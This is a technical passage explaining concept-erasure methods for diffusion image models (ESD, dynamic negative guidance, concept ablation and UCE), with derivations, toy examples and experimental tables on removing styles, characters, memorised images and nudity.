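In the ESD target, the displaced component's weight depends on the noise level. At m = 0.1, it is about 85%, and the harmless component has the remaining 15%. If the implied density were properly noised, the means would shrink in the same way, but the weights would stay fixed and the displaced component would dominate at every noise level.

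For a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise along the way, the outcome can be worked out. With the ESD target at η = 1 and no further guidance, a sample moves according to

dx/dm = −7 + 10 p(c | x),

starting from standard Gaussian noise at m = 0 and ending at m = 1. The posterior in pure noise is 0.1, so every sample sets off to the left. It turns back towards the concept only if the posterior rises above 0.7. Solving the equation numerically shows that only samples starting above about 2.75 end on the concept's side, which is 0.3% of them. Most of the others land near −7. The original model produced the concept 10% of the time, so the push does suppress it, but the nominal density would have allowed it less than one sample in a trillion.

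Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, give an exact formula for this difference. They show that a deterministic guided sampler draws from the nominal density multiplied by a correction that depends on the path leading to each sample. Their guidance weight can be any real number, and ESD's case corresponds to −η, for which the correction is

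exp(−½ η(1 + η) ∫ β_t ‖∇ log p_t(x_t | c) − ∇ log p_t(x_t)‖² dt),

where β_t is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. The factor penalises paths along which the conditional and unconditional scores disagree. For ESD, those are the paths that stay far from the concept, which the nominal density rewards. In the example, the exponent for a path to −7 comes to just under 25 in size, so the correction almost exactly cancels the factor e²⁵. This is why the concept keeps a visible share. The theorem assumes that the nominal density can be normalised, so it does not apply to concepts that fail the variance condition.

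Bradley and Nakkiran's closed-form solutions show what sampling produces in one case where the target density doesn't exist. Their example has a marginal variance of 2 and a concept variance of 1, which at η = 1 is the borderline case where the ratio is flat. They solved it for positive guidance, but the solutions also hold for negative weights. A weight of −1 gives a Gaussian with variance 4 for the deterministic sampler and 14/3 for the stochastic one, which adds fresh noise at each step. The two samplers therefore produce different distributions, both with at least twice the variance of the original data. At η = 1 and α = 7.5, the deterministic sampler's variance would be about 362.

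The same kind of gap appears with ordinary, positive guidance. Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, compared guided samples from a two-dimensional mixture with the density obtained by applying the power to clean data. As guidance increased, the samples moved apart and bunched together more than they would under that density. At a guidance weight of 5, some ended up where the original data are rare. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derived what they believe is the first closed-form guided density for a condition with several modes. Their theorem requires a positive guidance weight, so ESD's case still lacks a comparable solution.

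### Replacing the constant with an estimate of the odds

Replacing η with the posterior odds would make ESD target the complement. But the odds depend on p(c), the overall frequency of the concept, which can't be recovered from noise predictions. These are gradients of log densities, and constants such as p(c) vanish from a gradient. ESD uses a constant η, which doesn't require knowing p(c).

Dynamic negative guidance (DNG), a sampling method from 2025, estimates the posterior during generation. It begins with an assumed value and updates it after every step. The model's conditional and unconditional predictions each imply an average position for the next noisy image, which DNG compares with the position the sampler actually reached. With μ(c) and μ(∅) for those averages and σ_t² for the variance of the step, Takagi and Sugiyama write the update as

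log p(c | x_{t−1}) = log p(c | x_t) − [‖x_{t−1} − μ(c)‖² − ‖x_{t−1} − μ(∅)‖²] / (2σ_t²).

The concept's posterior probability rises when the sample moves closer to where the concept's prompt would have taken it, and the push away from the concept grows with it. If the sample moves the other way, the push fades and the sampler returns to the unconditional prediction. The update treats each reverse step as a Gaussian whichever prompt is used, and Takagi and Sugiyama point out that the resulting bias has no known bound.

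They compared DNG with the constant push on randomly arranged mixtures of 12 modes in three dimensions, three of which made up the concept. Every density in such a mixture has a formula, so they could measure how far each method's samples were from the true complement. "Leak" in the table is the concept's average posterior probability over the generated samples. The last column is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the samples would have to move to match draws from the complement. Figures are averages over 50 trials.

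| Sampler | Leak | Distance to complement |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.253 | 3.6 |
| Constant push, η = 0.5 | 0.068 | 9.7 |
| Constant push, η = 1 | 0.018 | 20.5 |
| DNG, odds × 1 | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| DNG, odds × 2 | 0.015 | 3.5 |
| Exact complement score | 0.012 | 1.5 |

The constant push, which is the same combination of predictions as ESD's target, removed the concept almost as thoroughly as the exact score. But its samples were much further from the complement than the unguided model's. They also collapsed onto a few of the nine harmless modes, so the distortion isn't limited to one dimension. DNG with unscaled odds kept the harmless modes but left some samples on the forbidden ones. Doubling the odds left fewer samples there but more than doubled the distance from the complement.

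Takagi and Sugiyama's own method generates many samples in parallel and trains a small classifier during generation to estimate the posterior. It then discards samples that look like the concept and duplicates others. It aims for a density of the form p(x) [1 − p(c | x)]^λ, which is the complement at λ = 1. On the mixtures, it matched the exact score's leak of 0.012, at a distance of 1.8. The classifier still requires p(c) or an estimate of it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they added this procedure to an existing method that steers generation away from reference images. With aeroplanes or four kinds of vehicle as the concept, the addition improved image quality for a given rate of avoidance.

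Another test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a prompt for a painting of a café terrace at night under a starry sky, which often produces images in Van Gogh's style. Constant negative guidance made the style less frequent only at an FID above 80. DNG reached an FID of 28.10 with an average style probability of 0.235, nearly the same as the 0.238 for ordinary outputs selected for not looking like Van Gogh. At its best settings, DNG did about as well as Safe Latent Diffusion, an older negative-guidance method designed for Stable Diffusion. Stronger settings only lowered image quality.

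All these tests apply the push at sampling time, without editing any weights, so they don't show how much of the distortion carries over to an ESD model.

 

In *Concept Removal Guidance*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) object that the posterior used in the odds is ambiguous for text prompts, because "not c" is not a single coherent class when c is an open-ended phrase. They add that the odds become extremely sensitive to error as the posterior approaches 1, so practical implementations have to cap it. For example, raising the posterior from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the odds from 99 to 999.

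Chang and colleagues raise the problem of overlapping conditions. In their toy dataset, some samples stayed in the mixed mode under guidance towards the complement of red, because some points there are blue. Similarly, if the posterior measures how likely an image is to carry the caption "Grumpy Cat", a photograph of Grumpy Cat captioned "angry cat" belongs to the complement, and an exact sampler would still produce it. Sampling from the complement removes the concept from the images only if c refers to what an image shows, which a text-to-image model learns about only through captions.

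## How concept ablation matches the predictions for an anchor prompt

ESD pushes sampling away from a concept and leaves open what appears in its place. In concept ablation, the editor chooses the replacement, the anchor a, which should be similar to the target or a broader category that includes it. The aim of Kumari and colleagues is to give the target prompt the distribution that the original model has for the anchor prompt. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

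KL(P ‖ Q) = E_P [log P − log Q],

which is zero only if P and Q are the same distribution, and they minimise

KL( p*(x_0, …, x_T | a) ‖ p_θ(x_0, …, x_T | c) ).

In the concept ablation paper, c is the anchor and c* is the target. The two distributions cover whole sampling paths, from pure noise x_T to the finished image x_0. Ignoring the intermediate steps cannot increase the KL divergence, so its value for paths is an upper bound on its value for finished images.

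### From the KL divergence to a squared difference

A derivation in the paper's appendix turns this aim into a loss on noise predictions. Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence*, repeat it in more detail. It starts from the fact that each sampling step depends only on the current noisy image and the prompt, so the probability of a path is a product:

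p(x_0, …, x_T | y) = p(x_T) Π_t p(x_{t−1} | x_t, y).

Both models start from the same pure noise, so p(x_T) cancels. The logarithm turns the remaining products into a sum,

Σ_t E [log p*(x_{t−1} | x_t, a) − log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)],

where the average runs over the paths that the original model takes for the anchor prompt. Each term involves only x_t and x_{t−1}, and the rest of the path integrates to one. Averaging over x_{t−1} first gives a KL divergence between two single steps:

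Σ_t E_{x_t ∼ p*(x_t | a)} KL( p*(x_{t−1} | x_t, a) ‖ p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ).

The sampler draws each step from a Gaussian whose variance σ_t² is the same for both models. For two such Gaussians, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ_t². Each mean has the form A_t x_t − B_t ε(x_t, y), with constants that come from the noise schedule. The x_t terms cancel, which leaves

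Σ_t w_t E_{x_t ∼ p*(x_t | a)} ‖ε*(x_t, a) − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖², with w_t = B_t²/(2σ_t²).

Other positive weights w_t would change which noise levels get priority in training, but the loss would still be zero only when the predictions match exactly.

The main text of the paper omits the square from the norm, both here and in the ordinary diffusion loss, but the appendix shows that it belongs there. Omitting it wouldn't change the exact solution of this loss, since a distance and its square reach zero together. It would matter for the noise-based loss described below, because minimizing squared error gives a mean, while minimizing unsquared distance gives a kind of median.

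Guidance has a simpler effect here than in ESD. If the edited model matches the anchor exactly and its unconditional prediction has not moved, the guided prediction for c is

ε*(∅) + α [ε*(a) − ε*(∅)],

which is what the original model gives for the anchor at the same scale. Typing "Grumpy Cat" then has the same effect as typing "cat", whatever α is. If training covers only a fraction λ of the distance, the guidance vector is a blend of the target's and the anchor's, with weights 1 − λ and λ. It has no reversed component, so an unfinished edit still steers partly towards the target.

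### The loss in practice

Computing the exact loss requires a partial sampling run for every noisy image and enough memory to hold both the frozen and the edited network. Kumari and colleagues avoid both requirements.

Concept ablation first builds a small dataset. For an object or character, ChatGPT writes 200 prompts that contain the anchor, such as "photo of a cat", and the original model generates 1,000 images from them. Replacing "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" turns each anchor prompt into a target prompt. For a style, the 200 prompts are captions similar to the word "painting", and adding "in the style of Van Gogh" or a variation turns them into target prompts. Training then adds noise to the generated images instead of running the sampler. In tests, 200 images did only slightly worse than 1,000 on related concepts, and 10,000 did no better. Using 10 or 50 prompts instead of 200 slowed convergence.

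The second saving is to take the anchor's prediction from the edited network itself:

L_model = E w_t ‖sg[ε_θ(x_t, a)] − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖².

The stop-gradient sg treats the first prediction as a constant, so the gradient moves the target's prediction towards the anchor's, not the reverse. But the two prompts share weights, so an update for "Grumpy Cat" can also shift the prediction for "cat". The loss doesn't prevent this, because it is zero for any network that makes the same prediction for both prompts, including one that draws Grumpy Cat for both.

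An ordinary denoising loss on anchor prompts and their images can hold the anchor in place:

λ E w_t ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, a)‖².

Kumari and colleagues say this term is necessary because a target prompt can contain the anchor, as "Grumpy Cat" contains "cat". Their appendix gives λ = 1 for Grumpy Cat and for memorised images, but no value for the other characters or for the artists' styles. If they trained those without the term, the model's predictions for the anchor probably changed little because training is short. When only cross-attention weights change, training runs for 100 steps at batch size 8 and takes about three minutes on two GPUs.

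### Model-based and noise-based ablation

L_model is the "model-based" variant. The "noise-based" variant pairs each target prompt with an anchor image and trains on these false pairs as if they were real data:

L_noise = E w_t ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖².

To find its optimum, write ε̄(x_t) for the average noise behind x_t when the clean image is one of the generated anchor images. At each noise level, the squared error splits into two parts:

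E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖² = E ‖ε̄(x_t) − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖² + E ‖ε − ε̄(x_t)‖².

Training can't change the second part, so the optimum is ε_θ(x_t, c) = ε̄(x_t). This describes the distribution of the generated images, by the identity between average noise and score. If the original model generated those images with an exact sampler and no guidance, their distribution is p*(x | a), and both losses have the same optimum.

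When the training images are generated with guidance, the noise-based loss treats them as samples from the plain conditional distribution. The user's sampler then applies guidance a second time, so the edited target prompt doesn't give the same images as the anchor prompt. Suppose that all images follow N(0, 1) and anchor images follow N(1, 1). The noise predictions are sx for the null prompt and s(x − m) for the anchor, where s and m depend only on the noise level, so sampling the anchor at guidance scale α gives images centred at α. A model that minimizes the noise-based loss predicts s(x − αm) for the target prompt, and guided sampling then centres its images at α². At α = 7.5, the anchor prompt gives images around 7.5 and the edited target prompt gives images around 56.

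The model-based loss avoids this problem because the generated images only determine where the loss compares the two predictions. The target is still the plain prediction for the anchor. Kumari and colleagues specify a 200-step sampler for the training images but no guidance scale, so the size of the effect in their experiments is unknown.

The noise-based loss also learns the same thing from a noisier target, because each training example supplies one random draw of ε, whereas the model-based loss supplies the network's estimate of the average. Kumari and colleagues' results fit this. They show the model-based variant after 100 training steps and the noise-based variant after 200. The model-based variant was better or about equal on related concepts, and the noise-based variant did visibly worse on the robot R2D2 and the cartoon fish Nemo. Raising the learning rate to speed up the noise-based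 variant produced artefacts. *Unmasking the Veil* (Garg and Tiwari, 2024) reproduced the comparison for Grumpy Cat and Van Gogh and also found that the noise-based variant converged more slowly.

### Forward and reverse KL

A KL divergence averages over its first distribution. In the derivation above, the first distribution is the anchor's, so training uses noisy pictures of cats. The reverse KL swaps the two distributions, so it averages the same squared difference over images that the edited model produces for "Grumpy Cat". Kumari and colleagues approximate this average with Grumpy Cat images from the original model.

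| Loss | Source of the noisy images | Value that the prediction for c should match |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based, forward KL | Original model, anchor prompt | Edited model's prediction for the anchor |
| Model-based, approximate reverse KL | Original model, target prompt | Edited model's prediction for the anchor |
| Noise-based | Original model, anchor prompt | The noise added to the image |
| ESD | Edited model, target prompt | Original model's ε*(∅) − ηg |

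Garg and Tiwari expect the two KL versions to behave alike because both reduce to a difference of noise predictions. An exact match on every noisy image would satisfy both, but a real network fits best on the images it trains on. The forward version hardly ever trains on lightly noised photographs of Grumpy Cat. The approximate reverse version trains on them constantly, but if the anchor is "cat", the model's prediction with that prompt is already close to its prediction with "Grumpy Cat", because Grumpy Cat is a cat. Both versions therefore have little effect on the model's ability to denoise a clearly visible Grumpy Cat, even with the target's own prompt.

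In the experiments, the approximate reverse version was marginally better on styles. On objects and characters, it suppressed the target about equally well but did slightly more damage to related concepts. It also removed famous Van Gogh paintings, which the forward version did not do without extra training. This is probably because its training images contain Van Gogh's motifs, while the forward version trains only on generic paintings. The loss also works with real pictures, though someone has to caption them by hand. Ten images each of Van Gogh's work and Grumpy Cat gave similar results, with slower convergence for Grumpy Cat.

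Novello and colleagues replace the KL divergence with other measures of mismatch. They show that this changes how training approaches the exact optimum, but not the optimum itself. With the squared Hellinger distance, the loss for each example becomes −exp(−d), where d is the squared difference between the two predictions. The gradient shrinks when d is large, so outliers have less influence. Their table for Grumpy Cat on Stable Diffusion 1.4 shows a trade-off, although they say that this version consistently dominates the original loss. After 2,000 steps, a classifier based on CLIP, which compares images with text, still recognised the target in 70% of images with the Hellinger version and 53% with the original loss. Recognition of the cartoon dog Snoopy, which should have survived, was 97% with the Hellinger version and 70% with the original.

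### Anchors that contain the target

Some pictures of cats are pictures of Grumpy Cat. If π is the share of the target among anchor images, then

p*(x | a) = π p*(x | c) + (1 − π) p*(x | a, ¬c),

and a model that matches the anchor exactly still produces the target with probability π. For noise predictions, the averaging argument for the null prompt applies within the category:

ε*(x_t, a) = p(c | x_t, a) ε*(x_t, c) + [1 − p(c | x_t, a)] ε*(x_t, a, ¬c).

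In the two-component example, the whole mixture can represent "cat" and the component at 3 can represent Grumpy Cat. If the edited model's prediction for the target prompt exactly matches the original prediction for the anchor, it equals the original null-prompt prediction, so one sample in ten is still Grumpy Cat. For a lightly noised point at the target's centre, the model's estimate of the clean point is 3.00, as it was before the edit.

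Better training can't fix this, because the forward KL penalises a model for leaving the target out. If the edited prompt in the example produced only the component at −2, with no Grumpy Cats, the forward KL on clean data would be about 0.93. The true reverse KL would be only about 0.10, because it averages over the cats the edited model produces, all of which are also common under the anchor. The approximation that Kumari and colleagues use would penalise the omission more than the true reverse KL does, because it averages over pictures of Grumpy Cat, where a model without Grumpy Cat differs most from the anchor.

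How much this matters depends on π. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the anchor as a "safe reference" for generation to move towards. A broad category is safe only if the target is rare in it. "Pet" would be a poor anchor for "dog" because many pictures of pets show dogs. Grumpy Cat is one of a great many cats, so the anchor "cat" rarely produces an image of him. Kumari and colleagues also had success with the narrower anchor "British Shorthair Cat", which excludes Grumpy Cat, and the broader "Felidae", the cat family.

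Larger comparisons of anchors come from work on other editing methods. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the type of anchor for ten targets. Anchors that overlapped the target suppressed it least, while unrelated anchors suppressed it more but did the most damage to other concepts. The best compromise was a "sibling", a concept from the same parent category that excludes the target's defining features. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly reports that mapping a concept to a synonym changed the model least, and that mapping it to a closely related concept of the same class preserved other concepts best.

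Besides overlap, an edit can fail because the method doesn't reach its target. When *SELECT* erased "dog" using the null prompt as the anchor, a classifier still recognised a dog in 97.5% of images. Very few images in general show dogs, so an exact match to the null prompt would have produced far fewer. The editing method, which computes new weights directly, must have fallen well short of that match. With a sibling as the anchor and related concepts explicitly protected, the figure was 3%.

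George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, object to anchors altogether, on the grounds that such objectives do not by themselves specify the distribution the model should have after erasure. They propose the target

p(x | y) ∝ p*(x | y) exp(−β E(x))

for every prompt y, where E(x) is zero for images without the concept and grows with the evidence for it. Among all distributions that keep the average of E below a chosen limit, this one is closest to the original in KL divergence. For the prompt "cat", it makes Grumpy Cat rarer and leaves the other cats in their original proportions, which the concept ablation loss doesn't attempt.

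The objection is too strong for the target prompts in the training set, because an exact match on those prompts makes the whole output distribution the same as the anchor's. The objection does hold for all other prompts. With a strong penalty on "Grumpy Cat", the model mostly produces the kinds of images that the original model produced in the few cases when it failed to draw the cat. An anchor gives the editor more control over what the user sees.

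### Memorised images

Overlap is hardest to avoid when the target is a single training picture that the model reproduces from its caption, because paraphrases of the caption often produce the same picture. Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write alternative captions until five of them produced a copy of the picture less than 30% of the time. Of the further paraphrases they tried, they added the three that produced copies most often to the target prompts and used the ten that produced copies least often as anchors. They then generated 1,000 images from the anchors and discarded the copies.

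In the noise-based variant, discarding copies of memorised images removes them directly from the distribution the model learns for the target prompt. The model-based variant alone would still match the model's prediction for the anchor prompt, which allows for copies. But the extra denoising loss on anchor pairs also uses the filtered images. As well as stabilising the anchor prediction, it trains that prediction away from the copies, and the prediction for the target prompt shifts with it.

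Kumari and colleagues ablated eight memorised images using the model-based variant, with all the U-Net's weights trainable. They counted a generated image as a copy if its similarity to the original was at least 0.5 on SSCD, a copy-detection model. The average share of copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. For the title of a news item about the video game *The Long Dark*, the share fell from 100% to zero. The highest remaining rate was 1.5%, for a Van Gogh café scene. These figures are for the training prompts, so they show that the edit works on those captions.

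### Objects, styles and a baseline that maximises the loss

The other main experiments covered four characters (Grumpy Cat, Snoopy, Nemo and R2D2) and four artists (Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and Greg Rutkowski). For each concept, Kumari and colleagues generated 200 images from ten new prompts and used CLIP to measure how much the images resembled the target. They did the same for related concepts that the edit should preserve, such as other cat breeds. The edited models generated the anchor when given the target's name, with small losses on the related concepts. Unrelated images changed little. The average FID on captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of photographs, was 16.99, compared with 16.35 for the original model.

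They compared this with a cruder approach that makes the network worse at denoising target images:

max(1 − L(x, c), 0) + λ ‖θ − θ*‖.

L is the ordinary diffusion loss on images of the target, and the second term keeps the new weights θ near the original weights θ*. This objective gives the network no replacement to learn. If L is the usual squared error per pixel, the limit of 1 on L is the error of a network that always predicts zero noise. As training went on, the baseline produced increasingly noisy pictures, and related concepts degraded more than under either ablation loss. The baseline comes closer to removal than concept ablation does because it directly worsens the prediction on images of the target, but it does so only with the target's prompt.

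An anchor can also help remove a combination of concepts without removing the individual concepts. When the model was trained with "kids" as the anchor for "kids with guns", along with ordinary denoising losses on images of kids and of guns, the prompt "kids with guns" produced pictures of children only. The pictures' CLIP similarity to "guns" fell from 0.60 to 0.52, while their similarity to "kids" barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62.

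Novello and colleagues later ran concept ablation alongside newer methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1. After concept ablation removed Van Gogh, the CLIP classifier still recognised the style in 20% of images, compared with 60% for ESD and 90% for UCE. It recognised concepts that should survive in 78% of images for concept ablation, 74% for ESD and 84% for UCE. Garg and Tiwari warn against reading too much into CLIP scores, which compare the whole picture with the whole prompt. In one of their tests, the Starbucks logo visibly disappeared from the images but the score fell only modestly. They conclude that no particular score marks a successful ablation.

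### What Kumari and colleagues do not guarantee

The loss covers only the target prompts in the dataset, and Kumari and colleagues note that a "different, distant text prompt" may still produce the target concept. After they ablated Van Gogh's style, the model could still generate *The Starry Night* when prompted with its title. They fix this by ablating the title too, which requires someone to notice the problem first. They also found slight damage to related concepts, such as Monet's style after they removed Van Gogh's.

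Garg and Tiwari tried indirect prompts on their own ablated models. A detailed description of R2D2 did not bring back the robot, and "Cafe terrace at night" did not bring back Van Gogh's style. But after they ablated a memorised bitcoin image, the model still produced it when given a vague sentence about volatile cryptocurrency investments.

Kumari and colleagues also note that someone with full access to the weights can train the concept back in. They expect that finding a prompt that still produces the concept would be much harder without full access to the weights, but they do not rule it out.

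## How UCE solves for new cross-attention weights

Like concept ablation, UCE aims to make the target's name behave like an anchor's. But its loss involves only text vectors and the matrices W_k and W_v that turn them into the keys and values of cross-attention, with no images, noise levels or noise predictions. If "Van Gogh" produces the same keys and values as "art", both have the same effect on the rest of the network.

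### The least-squares problem

The editor supplies two lists. The edit list E contains the concepts to change, each with a desired output, and the preserve list P contains concepts whose keys and values should stay as they are. Write W_old for one of the original matrices, c_i for the text vector of a concept in E, v_i* for its desired output, and c_j for the text vector of a concept in P. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues look for the matrix W that minimises

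Σ_E ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖².

This is ordinary linear regression, with text vectors as inputs and keys or values as outputs. The loss is quadratic in W, so its minimum is where the gradient vanishes:

Σ_E (W c_i − v_i*) c_iᵀ + Σ_P (W c_j − W_old c_j) c_jᵀ = 0.

Moving the terms without W to the right gives the normal equations,

W N = Σ_E v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ, with N = Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ,

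and multiplying by N⁻¹ gives the solution:

W_new = (Σ_E v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) N⁻¹.

N must be invertible. Each listed concept raises N's rank by at most one, and the text vectors of Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 components, so a list of fewer than 768 concepts cannot make N invertible. Gandikota and colleagues therefore also preserve every coordinate direction of the text space, which adds a multiple λI of the identity matrix to N. The same calculation gives a new W_k and W_v for every cross-attention layer, and updating all the layers takes less than a minute.

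### Targets and the older method TIME

To erase a concept, UCE sets its desired output to what the old matrix produces for an anchor a_i, so v_i* = W_old a_i. For an artist, the anchor is a general word such as "art". For concepts such as nudity, whose removal the paper calls moderation, the anchor is the null prompt. The project page of Gandikota and colleagues mentions the null prompt as an option for artists too. To change the mix of people that a word like "doctor" produces, UCE sets the target to W_old applied to the sum of the vector for "doctor" and multiples of the vectors for the attributes that should appear more often.

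UCE generalises TIME, an earlier method by Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov for changing a model's default assumptions. An editor could give "a pack of roses" the outputs of "a pack of blue roses", for example, so that the model stops assuming that roses are red. TIME's loss is

Σ_E ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + λ ‖W − W_old‖²,

where the last norm sums the squares of all the entries. UCE reduces to TIME when its preserve list holds only the coordinate directions, with weight λ. The penalty then resists change equally in every direction of the text space, whether or not any real prompt points that way. Gandikota and colleagues object that making doctors female could also make teachers female. Listing "teacher" in P adds resistance in the direction where the editor needs it.

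### The edit as a change of text vectors

Every target listed above is W_old times some text vector. With v_i* = W_old a_i, the matrix W_old comes out in front of the whole solution:

W_new = W_old M, with M = (Σ_E a_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ) N⁻¹.

*Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) gives the solution in this factored form, with the λI term in both brackets. M depends only on text vectors, not on the layer or on whether the weights produce keys or values, so one matrix describes the whole edit.

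In Stable Diffusion 1, the text enters the network only through W_k and W_v, and every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors. For any such vector e, the edited layer computes W_new e = W_old (M e). The edited model is therefore exactly the original model reading text vectors multiplied by M:

ε_θ(x_t, y) = ε*(x_t, M y),

where M y means that M multiplies each of the prompt's vectors. An editor could leave all the weights alone, insert M between the text encoder and the U-Net, and get the same images.

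The equation holds for every noisy image and noise level because M involves neither, and UCE chooses its edit from the text alone. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes a prompt's fixed keys and values from the cross-attention outputs, which reflect how the network uses those keys and values during denoising.

With a single target, M simplifies to

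M = I + (a − c) cᵀN⁻¹, so M e = e + (cᵀN⁻¹e)(a − c).

Every text vector e moves parallel to the line from the target to the anchor, by a distance that depends on how much e overlaps with the target c, measured through N⁻¹. Preserved vectors can move too, because least squares balances errors without forcing any of them to zero. In their paper on double projections, Zhang and colleagues derive that the keys and values of a preserved vector p shift |cᵀN⁻¹p|/(cᵀN⁻¹c) times as much as the target's.

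Their own method allows only updates that leave the outputs for listed vectors unchanged. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing one of ten object classes lowered recognition of the other nine by an average of 2.4 percentage points with this method and 6.7 with UCE. The method's update also has W_old as its leftmost factor, so the edited model is again equivalent to the original model given altered text input.

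### A worked example in two dimensions

Let W_old be the identity matrix, so that keys are simply the text vectors. The target is c = (1, 0), the anchor is a = (0, 1), and the preserve list contains only p = (0.6, 0.8). Then

- Σ_E a cᵀ + Σ_P p pᵀ has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (1.48, 0.64).
- N has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).
- N⁻¹ has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125).

Multiplying the first matrix by N⁻¹ gives M, with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25) and determinant −0.75. N is already invertible in this example, so λI is unnecessary.

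| Text vector | Listed as | Vector the original model reads after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | target | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | preserved | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | not listed | (0.45, 0.95) |
| (0, 1) | anchor, not preserved | (0.75, 0.25) |

The edit meets both requirements exactly. The target now maps to the anchor's original position, and the preserved vector hasn't moved. But the unlisted vector (0.8, 0.6) has moved in the same direction as the target and about a third as far, and the anchor has moved three quarters of the way to the target's old position. The objective doesn't penalise the anchor's movement, because it uses the anchor only to define where the target should map. In such a model, the prompt "art" would produce something close to what "Van Gogh" used to produce.

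In two dimensions, two requirements determine M completely, so the side effects are larger than normal. In 768 dimensions, editing a single target moves an unlisted vector only to the extent that the two overlap.

### When the target can be recovered

If M is invertible, the edit loses no information. For any text vector e, the edited model computes from M⁻¹e what the original model computed from e. In the example, the vector (−1/3, 4/3) produces the target's original keys. A user who can feed vectors directly into the network can therefore generate the target as well as before. Anyone who knows the two lists can also recompute M with the public text encoder and undo the edit, since W_new M⁻¹ = W_old. A user who can only type prompts is more limited, because the encoder may not produce any vector close to the one required.

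For a single target, the determinant shows how much of the distinction between target and anchor survives. Applying M to their difference gives

M(c − a) = [1 − cᵀN⁻¹(c − a)] (c − a),

and the factor in square brackets is also the determinant of M. In the example, the difference (1, −1) becomes (−0.75, 0.75).

If the anchor is on the preserve list and the edit fits both requirements exactly, then M c = a and M a = a, so M(c − a) = 0 and M has no inverse. M then maps text vectors that differ only in the direction c − a to the same output, and no text vector satisfies M e = c. In practice, the λI term keeps the determinant slightly above zero. For a target and anchor of length one at right angles, with λ = 0.01, about 1% of the difference remains. Recovering c would then require the text vector 101c − 100a, which is about 140 times as long as c and unlike anything the text encoder was trained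 to produce.

Even this loss is only on the text side. UCE does not change the layers that process the image, so they can still denoise a visible Grumpy Cat if they get suitable text vectors. The null prompt supplies such vectors if M leaves them in place.

When the preserve list holds only the coordinate directions, as in TIME, the determinant is

(λ + cᵀa)/(λ + cᵀc).

If the target and anchor embeddings have length one and an inner product of 0.6, and λ is small, the edit moves the target's output almost exactly to the anchor's old output. But it also moves the anchor's output away from the target's by about 60% of the original distance between them, so about 60% of the difference between the two outputs remains.

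### The null prompt

The null prompt's text vectors pass through the same W_k and W_v, so M changes them too unless the preserve list keeps them fixed. The unconditional prediction becomes ε*(x_t, M∅), which is what the original model would predict for a slightly different text. The network denoises as well as before, but the reference point for guidance shifts for every prompt.

The direction of the shift depends on the lists. If (0, 1) in the example is the null prompt, it moves three quarters of the way towards the target. The unconditional prediction then leans towards the concept, so guidance for any other prompt pushes away from it, much as a negative prompt would. If only the coordinate directions are preserved and ∅ and c have a positive overlap, the null prompt moves in the opposite direction, which adds a slight push back towards the target to the guidance for every prompt.

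Moderation is the most sensitive case because the null prompt is the anchor. Guidance depends on the difference between the predictions for c and ∅, and the edit multiplies the difference between their text vectors by the determinant of M. If the null prompt is not preserved and the determinant is 0.6, the model keeps roughly 60% of its original guidance towards the concept, assuming its predictions respond about linearly to the text. This may partly explain why the directly computed edit in *SELECT* failed to erase dogs with the null prompt as its anchor. Preserving the null prompt would remove the problem, but it takes more than one entry because Stable Diffusion pads even an empty prompt to 77 text vectors.

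In Gandikota and colleagues' nudity test, which used 4,703 images from a benchmark of risky prompts, UCE reduced the number of images flagged for nudity by 49%. ESD-u, the version of ESD that trains the layers outside cross-attention, reduced it by 64%, while the version that trains only cross-attention performed about as well as UCE. UCE disturbed other images less than either version of ESD did. Its effect on such a benchmark is limited because a prompt that suggests nudity without using the word changes only to the extent that its text vectors overlap with those on the edit list.

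### Erasing hundreds of artists

UCE can handle many concepts in a single solution. Gandikota and colleagues erased n of 1,000 artists and preserved the rest, then generated images from 30,000 MS-COCO captions. They used LPIPS, a perceptual distance, to compare each image with the original model's image for the same caption and starting noise.

| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
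| None (original model) | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

When UCE erases up to 100 artists, the model's images change but still match their captions. Real photographs score 30.41 for matching the same captions. With 500 artists erased, the model breaks down. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a "critical mass of artists" to generate images well, and that erasing too many damages the visual knowledge it gained in training.

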